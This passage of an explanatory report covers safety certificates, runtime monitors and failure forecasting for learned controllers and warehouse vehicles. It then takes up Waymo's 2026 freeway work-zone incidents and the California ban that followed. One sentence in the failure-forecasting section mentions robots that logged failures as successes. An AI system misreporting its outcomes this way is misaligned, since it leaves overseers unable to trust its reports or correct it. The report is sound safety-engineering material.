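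This margin covers only the time until the next measurement. A vehicle travelling at 2 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs a full metre to stop, so if the obstacle is stationary, it has to start braking while the gap is at least 1.2 metres. A barrier function takes such limits into account. It is a function h of the state that is positive where the vehicle can still stay safe and zero at the edge of that region. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain that such functions replace a question about every possible future path with a condition that an engineer can check state by state. The usual condition is

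rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. When h is large it may fall quickly, but as it nears zero its fall must slow down. A controller that obeys this rule at every instant never lets h drop below zero.

Real controllers apply the rule only at sampling times and hold each command until the next sample. Let h be the distance to a line and α be 20 per second. When the vehicle is 0.1 metres from the line, the rule allows it to approach at 2 m/s. If the controller updated its command continuously, the vehicle would slow down smoothly and never reach the line. With one update every 0.1 seconds, it travels 0.2 metres before the next command and ends up 0.1 metres past the line.

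Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, add a margin for this effect. Let Δ be the sampling time, r the rate of change of h at the sampling time, and M a bound on how quickly that rate can itself change. After an elapsed time t,

h(t) ≥ h(0) + rt − ½Mt².

The controller picks a command that makes the right-hand side nonnegative at t = Δ. The right-hand side starts at h(0), which is also nonnegative, and its graph bends downwards, so it stays nonnegative between t = 0 and t = Δ. The guarantee therefore covers every moment until the next command. It requires r to be ½MΔ higher than it would otherwise have to be, so halving the sampling time halves this margin.

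Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to drive around a circular obstacle and reach a target behind it within five seconds, with a new command every 0.1 seconds. With an ordinary barrier function, the robot cut into the obstacle when it started facing the obstacle or turned 15 degrees away. The added margin prevented this, but it was so restrictive that, from all four starting angles, the robot reached a point where no permitted command satisfied all the constraints. With a relaxed version, which lets h fall faster towards zero but never below it, the robot reached the target safely from every angle.

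When no command satisfies every constraint, a vehicle in service needs a fallback, such as an emergency stop separately shown to be safe. The method also assumes an exact model without random disturbances, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

### Supermartingale certificates

If random disturbances can always push the vehicle into danger, no proof can exclude danger completely, but a supermartingale certificate can limit its probability. The certificate is a function B of the state with three properties:

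- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average value of B one step later is at most B + c.

For any number of steps n, these properties imply

P(reaching an unsafe state within n steps) ≤ B(start) + cn.

To prove this, imagine a large number of runs and freeze each one as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. Frozen runs do not change, so the average of B over all runs still grows by at most c per step and is at most B(start) + cn after n steps. Every frozen run contributes at least 1 to this average and every other run at least 0, so the share of runs that reached an unsafe state is at most the average. Because of the freezing, this share includes a run that enters an unsafe state at step 10 and would have left it at step 11.

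Suppose a check finds that B is 0.001, and a proof shows that c is 10⁻⁶ per trip. The risk over the next 6,000 trips is then at most

0.001 + 6,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.7%.

When c is zero, B is a nonnegative supermartingale, a quantity that is never negative and never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a quantity ever reaches level a is at most its starting value divided by a. For example, a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100. When c is positive, B plus c times the number of remaining steps is a supermartingale, and applying Ville's inequality to it gives the same bound as the argument with frozen runs.

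In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) use the version with c = 0 to bound the probability of ever leaving a safe region. They point out that this probability, as a function of the starting state, meets the conditions, so the best possible certificate gives the exact risk. In one of their examples, a counter starts at 10, goes up by one with probability 0.51 and down by one otherwise, and stops for good if it reaches 0. Their certificate shows that the probability of ever reaching 50 is at most 38%, which is the true value.

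The required value of c depends on the length of a step. If a step is one control action of 0.1 seconds and a trip takes 80 seconds, the interval has 4.8 million steps, and c would have to be about 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ to give the same 0.7%. The certificate also applies to the state only once per step. To cover the time in between, the designer can enlarge the unsafe region by the 0.2 metres that the gap might shrink during a step. If a step is a whole trip, the state has to record any failure during the trip.

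### Starting the next interval

A certificate can account for hidden faults. In the example used earlier to choose the check interval, a sound vehicle has a collision on one trip in 10 million and develops an unnoticed fault on one trip in a million. A faulty vehicle has a collision on one trip in 1,000. Let B be 0 for a sound vehicle and 1 for one that is faulty or has already had a collision. B grows by an average of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per trip from a sound state, and cannot grow from a faulty state because it is already 1. After a check that finds every fault, the risk of a collision in the next 6,000 trips is therefore at most 0.66%. The exact figure under the same assumptions is 0.56%.

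If the check can miss faults, the operator does not know the value of B at the start. The theorem of Abate, Giacobbe and Roy allows for this by using the average of B over the possible starting states. A 0.1% chance that the vehicle still has a fault gives a starting value of 0.001.

At the next check, the operator recalculates this value. If it is still 0.001 or less, and neither the policy nor the surroundings have changed, the same proof covers another 30 days. If a mechanic's findings put the chance of a fault at 5%, the bound for the next interval is at least 5%, and the operator should repair the vehicle before returning it to service.

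Checking more often does not lower the bound from this simple certificate, because it counts every fault as a collision. A tighter certificate assigns a faulty vehicle the probability that it will collide before the next check, which is 1 − 0.999ᵏ with k trips left. Just after a check, this probability is 99.8% if the next check is a month away and 18% if it is a day away. With daily checks, the bound over a year is about 1.4%, which agrees with the earlier direct calculation.

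### Learning a certificate and verifying it

For a vehicle with only a few possible conditions, an engineer can write B by hand. For one that moves continuously, a common approach is to let a neural network represent B:

1. A training program samples states and adjusts the network until the three properties hold at those states.
2. A verifier checks the properties for all states. It typically divides the state space into small cells and computes limits on B, and on its average next value, across each cell.
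3. If the verifier finds a violation, the training program adds that state to its samples and continues.

The network counts as a proof only once it passes the verifier's check. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction when they define a certificate as a function whose properties, if they hold, establish safety. They add that calling a function a certificate does not imply that it can be verified efficiently.

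The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Wang and colleagues use a simple car model with five variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. Dividing each variable into 100 parts gives 10¹⁰ cells, and a program that checks a million cells a second would finish in about three hours. Ten variables would give 10²⁰ cells, and the same program would take three million years. Good verifiers use larger cells where the properties hold easily, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

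A small c also requires smaller cells. Suppose the average change in B can vary by up to 1 per metre of position. In a cell 1 cm wide, the change near the edge can be 0.005 higher than at the centre. To prove that B grows by at most 10⁻⁶ on average anywhere in the cell, the verifier needs B to fall by about 0.005 on average at the centre. If the average change at the centre is zero, the cell can be at most two micrometres wide.

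Polynomials are easier to verify than neural networks. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy search for a polynomial certificate and a polynomial control policy together, using a solver that handles whole regions at once. This works only if the system's motion can be written in a suitable form, which rules out a policy that steers by camera images.

Training a control policy often produces a possible certificate as a by-product. Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate a value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state. With the one-off, undiscounted penalty of 1 per failure described earlier, the value function is the failure probability, which is the best possible certificate. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, its average grows by about 1% per step while the system is safe, so after 500 steps the bound is 152 times the starting value. An estimated value function also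 contains errors, so the verifier still has to check it.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for tasks such as reaching a target and staying there. The policy earns a reward of 1 per step at the target, and the certificate is the highest possible value minus the policy's actual value. If the policy needs exactly ten more steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the certificate is 9.56. It falls to 8.65 after one step and to zero at the target.

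They tested this on a slippery maze of 20 × 20 squares, in which the robot moves in the intended direction two thirds of the time and sideways otherwise. For each of eight tasks, they took one policy that succeeds with probability 1 and one that does not. The certificates were valid for all eight policies of the first kind and none of the second. They did not distinguish a rejected policy that succeeded 83% of the time from one that succeeded 2% of the time. The method can therefore prove that a policy succeeds with probability 1, but it does not bound the failure probability of other policies. It also needed the exact transition probabilities and has not yet been tested on neural networks or continuous motion.

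### When the model is wrong

Small errors in the model add up over an interval. If B really grows by 10⁻⁵ per trip instead of 10⁻⁶, the bound in the warehouse example rises from 0.7% to 6.1%.

We can calculate how accurate the model has to be. B can be capped at 1 without affecting the proof. Then, if the model's probability for every possible set of outcomes of a trip is within δ of the true probability, its average of B after the trip is also within δ of the true average. Over n trips, this error adds at most nδ to the bound. To keep the addition below 1% over 6,000 trips, δ must be no more than about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

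If the model omits an event, such as a sprinkler soaking the floor, the operator would need about 1.8 million trips without that event to show with 95% confidence that it is rare enough. Certifying a 1% interval risk without a proof would take the same number of trips. A proof reduces the need for evidence only about things that engineers understand well enough to model, such as how the vehicle moves and brakes.

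One approach is to prove safety for a whole range of models. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) treat an unknown quantity, such as a rate of slipping, as a part of the state that never changes, so the certificate has to hold for every value in the range. When no single certificate covers the range, their program splits it in half and tries each part separately.

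The test problem was a point moving along a line, in three versions with different unknown quantities. For each part of the range, the program had to prove either that some controller reaches a distant target with probability at least 0.9, or that every controller misses it with probability at least 0.1. On a machine with 72 virtual processor cores, it settled 87.5% of the range within three minutes in two of the versions. In the third, it settled 85% in 91 seconds but had not reached 87.5% after 15 minutes. These problems have only one variable and involve probabilities far from one in a million, and each unknown quantity adds a dimension to the proof.

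Another approach is to learn the model from data and allow for its errors. *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* (Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues, 2024) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an error band with each prediction. The controller chooses commands that satisfy the barrier condition even if the error is as large as the band allows. When the band becomes too wide to find such a command reliably, the controller gathers new data and updates the model. The constraints also include a margin for the sampling time.

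Safety then holds with high probability, provided the error band is correct. This requires exact measurements of the vehicle's state, limits on how abruptly the unknown forces can change, and prior knowledge of part of the system. Lederer and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated adaptive cruise control. The method learns how a vehicle responds to its controls, which is a smaller problem than learning everything that could happen in a warehouse.

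### Certificates verified by sampling

When there are too many cells to check, a tester can check the certificate at randomly chosen states instead. If 100,000 of them show no violation, then with 95% confidence at most 0.003% of states violate the conditions. This is much weaker than a proof, because the vehicle may spend a lot of its time in that 0.003%, for instance if the violations are all beside a busy loading dock.

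It is better to sample whole trips and check the conditions at every state along the way. Let q be the probability that a trip includes at least one violation. Until the first violation the original proof applies, so

interval risk ≤ B(start) + cn + nq.

Keeping the last term below 1% over 6,000 trips again takes about 1.8 million trips without a violation, or 50 hours in a simulator that runs a trip in a tenth of a second. A tester with that many trips could also count the collisions and get a similar bound without a certificate. The certificate is still useful because an operator can monitor its value at the vehicle's current state during the interval.

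Checking the average growth of B at a single state can be harder than finding the states. If the tester estimates the average from random outcomes and knows only that B lies between 0 and 1, they need about 1.5 × 10¹² outcomes to measure growth to within 10⁻⁶ using Hoeffding's inequality. To avoid sampling this much, the tester needs a formula for the average or a B that hardly varies between outcomes.

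The most practical way to handle high dimensions may be to prove less. Wang and colleagues describe safety filters, which let any policy propose an action and replace it only when the certificate shows it would be unsafe. The proof then covers the filter and its fallback action, such as braking, and the designer does not have to analyse the learned policy. For the warehouse vehicle, the state might consist of its speed, heading and distance to the nearest obstacle, which are few enough variables to check exhaustively.

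The filter still depends on its measurements. If the distance sensor misses a person on one trip in a million, and the proof doesn't cover those trips, the operator has to add 0.6% to the bound for the interval, almost as much as the 0.7% from the certificate.

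## Monitoring between checks and deciding when a certificate has lapsed

A fault that appears the day after a check can go unnoticed for 29 days, and a change in the warehouse can invalidate a proof without anyone noticing. An operator can detect both problems sooner by monitoring the vehicle while it works, but running an ordinary statistical test after every trip creates 6,000 chances a month to mistake bad luck for a fault.

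### Counting failures with an e-process

An e-process is a running score of the evidence against a claim, and the operator can read it at any time without adding to the risk of a false alarm. Suppose the certificate puts the vehicle's failure probability at no more than 10⁻³ per trip, and the operator worries that it has risen to 10⁻². The score starts at 1. After each trip, the operator multiplies it by a likelihood ratio, the probability of that trip's outcome at the feared rate divided by its probability at the certified rate:

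- after a failure, 0.01/0.001 = 10
- after a success, 0.99/0.999 = 0.991

If the true rate is 10⁻³, the average factor is 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. The score therefore never grows on average while the certificate is true, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the false-alarm probability to at most 1%, the operator raises the alarm when the score reaches 100. This limit holds over the whole life of the monitor, even if someone reads the score after every trip.

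If the true failure rate is 10⁻², the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.0141 per trip and must reach ln 100, or about 4.6, to trigger the alarm. Dividing 4.6 by 0.0141 gives about 330 trips, with about three failures. The exact average is closer to 400 trips and four failures, because the failure that triggers the alarm usually raises the score well above 100.

The vehicle makes 400 trips in two days. If the operator waited for the monthly check instead, it would average 3,000 trips and 30 failures between the change and the check. The monitor is much better than waiting when the failures are stalls and late deliveries.

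The alarm can't prevent the first failure. Two failures multiply the score by exactly 100, and a single success before or between them leaves it below the threshold, so in practice the alarm needs at least three failures. Lowering both rates tenfold makes the alarm take ten times as long but leaves the number of failures before it about the same. If the failure is a collision with a person, a monitor has to track something that changes before the first failure.

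### Watching a certificate's value

A supermartingale certificate provides an earlier sign, because its value B is supposed not to rise on average while the vehicle is safe. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, turned this condition into an e-process. After each control step, their monitor multiplies the score by

1 + λ × (change in B),

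where λ is a stake that the monitor sets before the step. The stake is large if B has recently been rising steadily and zero if it has been falling. If B goes from 0.2 to 0.3 with a stake of 2, the score grows by 20%. As long as the certificate is valid, no way of choosing the stake can make the score grow on average. The stake never exceeds 1/B, which keeps the score from going negative.

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on small simulated systems, with the false-alarm probability limited to 5% per 400-step run. For two systems with valid certificates, they simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states, and the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. For two systems with invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of starting states.

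An alarm means that the proof has probably failed, but the system may still be safe. In one of the two systems with an invalid certificate, 47% of runs raised an alarm at a stricter setting, but none left the safe region. In the other, 43% of runs left the safe region, and stopping at the alarm cut this to 23%.

The monitor can also use a threshold that changes during the run. A patient threshold starts high so that brief disturbances don't trigger an alarm, and an impatient one starts low. Cao and colleagues compared the two on a robot arm controlled by a learned policy. They introduced faults such as rotating the commands by 90 degrees or more, or pushing constantly on the hand. An alarm locked the arm's brakes. The false-alarm limits in the table follow from their theorem.

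| Response to the fault | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the safe area |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | 46.1% |
| Stop, patient threshold | 10% | 36.1% |
| Stop, constant threshold | 10% | 22.2% |
| Stop, impatient threshold | 27% | 10.6% |

There were no alarms in the fault-free runs of the closed-loop test. In many of the faulty runs that the impatient monitor failed to stop, the arm left the safe area within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to stop it. The faults were also severe. Even when nothing stopped the arm, it completed its task in only 7% of the faulty runs.

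The score resets to 1 at the start of each run, so the false-alarm limit covers only one run. At 5% per trip, the warehouse could have up to 300 false alarms a month. To limit the chance of any false alarm in the month to 5%, the operator would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 120,000. The monitor would then need about four times as much evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale, before each alarm.

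Giacobbe and colleagues keep one score for as long as the system runs and limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. A single score like the one for the failure count above falls to about 0.0001 after 1,000 trips without a failure, and a new fault then takes roughly 1,000 trips to detect instead of 400. Giacobbe and colleagues avoid this delay by dividing the initial score of 1 into many parts and holding some back, so the monitor can later start using parts that earlier trips haven't reduced.

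Their accounts also differ in which past observations set the stake. Some weight all observations equally, some give more weight to recent ones, and some give more weight to those from nearby states. The last kind is useful if the certificate fails only in one place, such as a wet loading dock. The table shows how many of 50 runs each kind detected and, where at least half the runs raised an alarm, the median delay, measured in number of observations.

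| Disturbance | Equal weights | Recent observations | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Controller weakened by 5% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Controller weakened by 20% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

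With the controller weakened by 5%, the certificate was invalid at every step, but each version of the monitor missed it in more than half the runs. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a bound that explains why. If the violation raises the monitor's normalised evidence by at least ε per observation on average, an alarm follows with probability 1 − γ within

(8/ε²) × ln[1/(αργ)]

observations, where ρ is the capital in a suitable account. Halving the violation therefore quadruples the guaranteed delay. For the controller weakened by 20%, ε was about 0.038. If one account held all the capital, the bound would guarantee an alarm within about 33,000 observations with 95% probability. The observed delays were much shorter, but with a violation a quarter as large, as in the 5% case, a sixteenfold increase would put them beyond 20,000.

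### Predicting failures from inside the policy

Most learned policies have no certificate to monitor, so engineers often train a second, smaller network to predict from the policy's internal activity whether the current run will fail. They usually train this failure monitor before deployment and leave it unchanged, so it can go out of date along with the policy.

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, measured how much worse a fixed monitor predicts failures after the task or policy changes, using 434 recorded runs of four policies on real robot arms. They calculated the chance that a failing run received a higher risk score than a successful run of the same task. Guessing gives 0.5. The monitor scored 0.62 on the task it had learned from and 0.536 after an unannounced switch to another task or policy version.

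Their own monitor updates the last layer of its network after each run, according to whether the run succeeded. It scored 0.656 after the switch. In the first ten runs after a switch it was no better than the fixed monitor, at 0.53, but by runs 21 to 30 it had reached 0.71. The periods just after a change are therefore still poorly protected.

The monitor also adjusts its alarm threshold, but only after successful runs, since an alarm is false only if the run succeeds. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These adjustments cancel out on average when one successful run in ten has a false alarm. In simulation, this kept false alarms at 8% to 9% of successful runs overall, but the rate rose to between 19% and 37% when lighting and objects changed together.

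On the main simulated test, the monitor flagged 48% of failing runs early, compared with 39% for the fixed monitor, and had a slightly lower rate of early false alarms (7.3% compared with 9.0%). "Early" means before the quickest successful run of that task would have ended, which may still be too late to prevent the failure.

These rates would be hard to accept in a warehouse. The simulated policies failed in at least 12% of runs, but the vehicle is allowed to fail on at most one trip in 1,000. In a month with six failures, a monitor with the same rates would catch about three of them early and raise about 440 false alarms. It also learns from the recorded outcome of each run, so if the vehicle logs failures as successes, as Bedi's robots did, the monitor will learn to treat those failures as normal.

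### Requiring evidence before a policy may act

All of these monitors let the system run until evidence builds up against it. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reverses this for language models, letting a model answer only once there is evidence that its answers are good enough. In the main example, a hospital allows at most 5% of the answers its assistant releases to fail an automatic check, for instance of dosages.

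The model attaches a confidence score to each answer, based on how often it reaches the same answer when asked several times. The method runs a separate e-process for each of 15 confidence thresholds, testing the claim that answers above that threshold fail too often. A correct answer raises the e-process's value and an error lowers it. When the value is high enough, the method certifies that threshold, and the model may then release answers that meet the least strict certified threshold. If no threshold has been certified, the model releases no answers.

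Khosravi and Huo tested 480 streams of answers on eight sets of medical, legal, financial and other questions, with error budgets between 5% and 30%. No stream exceeded its budget. In the main comparison, the model answered 52.7% of questions on average. On one set of medical exam questions with a budget of 20%, 31.5% of the model's answers were wrong overall, but only 11.4% of those it released.

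When the questions were reordered so that the error rate shifted during the stream, all 160 streams again stayed within budget, but in nine of the 16 scenarios the model never answered. A version for changing conditions discards old certifications at set times and requires the model to requalify. In both versions, the budget covers only the errors that the automatic check can find.

This approach is slow when errors have to be rare. With an error budget of 0.1%, Khosravi and Huo's limit on stakes means the score can grow by at most 0.05% per correct answer. At 95% confidence across 15 thresholds, the first certification would take about 12,400 answers without an error. A warehouse vehicle makes fewer trips than that in two months, and it collects no evidence while parked.

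### What has to follow an alarm

An alarm reduces risk only if the vehicle responds to it, for example by stopping, slowing down or handing over to a simpler backup controller. The operator has to show in advance that this response is safe. A backup that uses the same dirty camera as the learned policy may miss the same hazards. Stopping is usually safe for a pallet vehicle in an aisle, but a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger.

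The risk from a delayed alarm is easy to calculate. Consider again the vehicle that fails on one trip in a million until an unnoticed change makes it fail on one in 1,000. The chance of such a change during the month is about 6%. If a monitor stops the vehicle D trips after the change, the expected number of failures in the month is about

6,000 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.06 × D × 10⁻³.

| Arrangement | Expected failures per month |
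|---|---|
| Monthly check only | 0.186 |
| Monitor with a delay of 200 trips | 0.018 |
| The same monitor, but it misses 20% of changes | 0.052 |

The missed changes contribute more risk than the delay does, because each one lasts until the monthly check. Reporting a monitor's detection rate along with its delay is therefore worthwhile, since the median delay covers only the changes it caught. A monitor that counts failures could not achieve a delay of 200 trips, because the vehicle would have had only 0.2 failures on average by then.

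Detection delay also matters within a trip. If a monitor needs 15 readings at ten a second to detect a problem, a vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels 3 metres before the alarm and another metre while braking. The monitor can prevent a collision only if the first warning sign appears when the vehicle is at least 4 metres from the obstacle.

False alarms can also cause accidents. Suppose a sudden stop has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an accident, such as a pallet sliding off. A monitor that wrongly stops the vehicle on 8.5% of trips then adds 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ to the accident probability per trip, almost doubling the original one in a million.

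After an alarm, the operator needs to find the cause before returning the vehicle to service. Resetting the score to 1 and carrying on would discard the evidence, and a real fault could then cause harm for another full detection delay.

### What ends a certificate before its date

Monitors are slow to detect small changes, so an operator should also end a certificate as soon as anyone knows that its assumptions no longer hold. A simple bound shows how little change it takes. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. If a change shifts the distribution of each step's outcome by at most η in total variation, whatever state the vehicle is in, then for an episode of H steps

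|new failure probability − old failure probability| ≤ Hη.

To see why, we can compare a trip in the old warehouse with the same trip in the new one. We link their random events so that the trips diverge with probability at most η at each step, and therefore at most Hη over H steps. If they never diverge, either both fail or neither does.

With 500 steps and η = 10⁻⁵, the failure probability could change by 0.5 percentage points, which is five times a ceiling of 10⁻³. A policy certified at 0.1% might then fail on 0.6% of trips. To limit the change to a tenth of the ceiling, η must be no more than 2 × 10⁻⁷. If a new kind of event never happens in a month of operation, or three million steps, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that it is rarer than about 10⁻⁶ per step.

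The bound describes the worst case. Many changes of this size do no harm, but the operator needs a separate argument to show that a given change is harmless.

Changed conditions include new rack layouts, heavier loads, different lighting and more people on foot. If the operator finds such a change in the vehicle's logs, they can restrict the vehicle to the conditions the original test still covers. For example, if a roof starts leaking, a certificate for dry floors can remain valid on dry days.

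New hardware can also invalidate a certificate, even if it is better than the old. A new camera may produce sharper images than the policy saw in training, and new brakes change how the vehicle responds to every braking command. GS and colleagues found that 5% noise on the sensor readings made one policy fail 13 times as often, so a replacement sensor with slightly different errors justifies at least a short new test.

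An updated policy needs a new certificate unless someone can show that it behaves like the old one. The Hη bound rarely helps here because, if the policy always picks the same action in a given state, any change to that action can shift the distribution by as much as 1. The operator can instead replay logged trips through the new policy and count those in which it would ever have chosen a different action. If this happens on a fraction w of trips, the failure probability changes by at most w, since the two policies behave identically on all the others. If there are no differences in 30,000 representative trips, w is at most 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. This method works for policies that choose from a short list of commands, but rarely for continuous steering, where the commands will nearly always differ slightly.

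A fleet policy that keeps learning in service, like the one in *Learning While Deploying*, would need this treatment after every update. More generally, a test result does not carry over to a system that behaves differently after testing.

### Waymo's freeway service in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a strong safety record in 2026 but still lost permission to use California's freeways. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or 841 fewer crashes. The analysis counts crashes regardless of fault.

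In an earlier version of the analysis, with data through March, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers. The human figure includes an upward correction because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 73%. The reduction varied from 62% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

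*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an independent analysis by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The human rates cover surface streets, not freeways. Waymo adjusts them for where in each city its cars drive most, but not for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The average also includes only crashes, so driving through a closed work zone without hitting anyone doesn't change it.

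Waymo's cars had been driving into closed freeway work zones for months. Waymo paused freeway rides in May to improve how the cars handled construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Freeway rides resumed in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

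On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. The company said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It continued to test cars on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

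The low average injury crash rate is compatible with the ban. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through a freeway work zone, and Waymo's cars are 100 times as likely to have an injury crash there as elsewhere. The overall rate would rise by only 1%, from 0.71 to about 0.72 per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%. An operator who watched only the overall rate would miss the problem, but one who also tracked the share of encountered work zones that the cars entered would see it before anyone was hurt.

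The number of crashes can also rise while the rate per mile falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while the crash rate per million miles fell. The rate helps a passenger judge the risk of one ride, but a city that wants to limit yearly crashes also needs to know how many miles the fleet will drive.

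Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers the current system of collecting crash data too poor for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion. The freeway ban relied on specific incidents instead. It covered every freeway in California, although the November incidents had happened on only two. Waymo's service on surface streets continued.

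Waymo had made corrections for the same kind of failure before the November incidents, so a new software version was weak evidence that the company had solved the problem. Before lifting the ban, the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.
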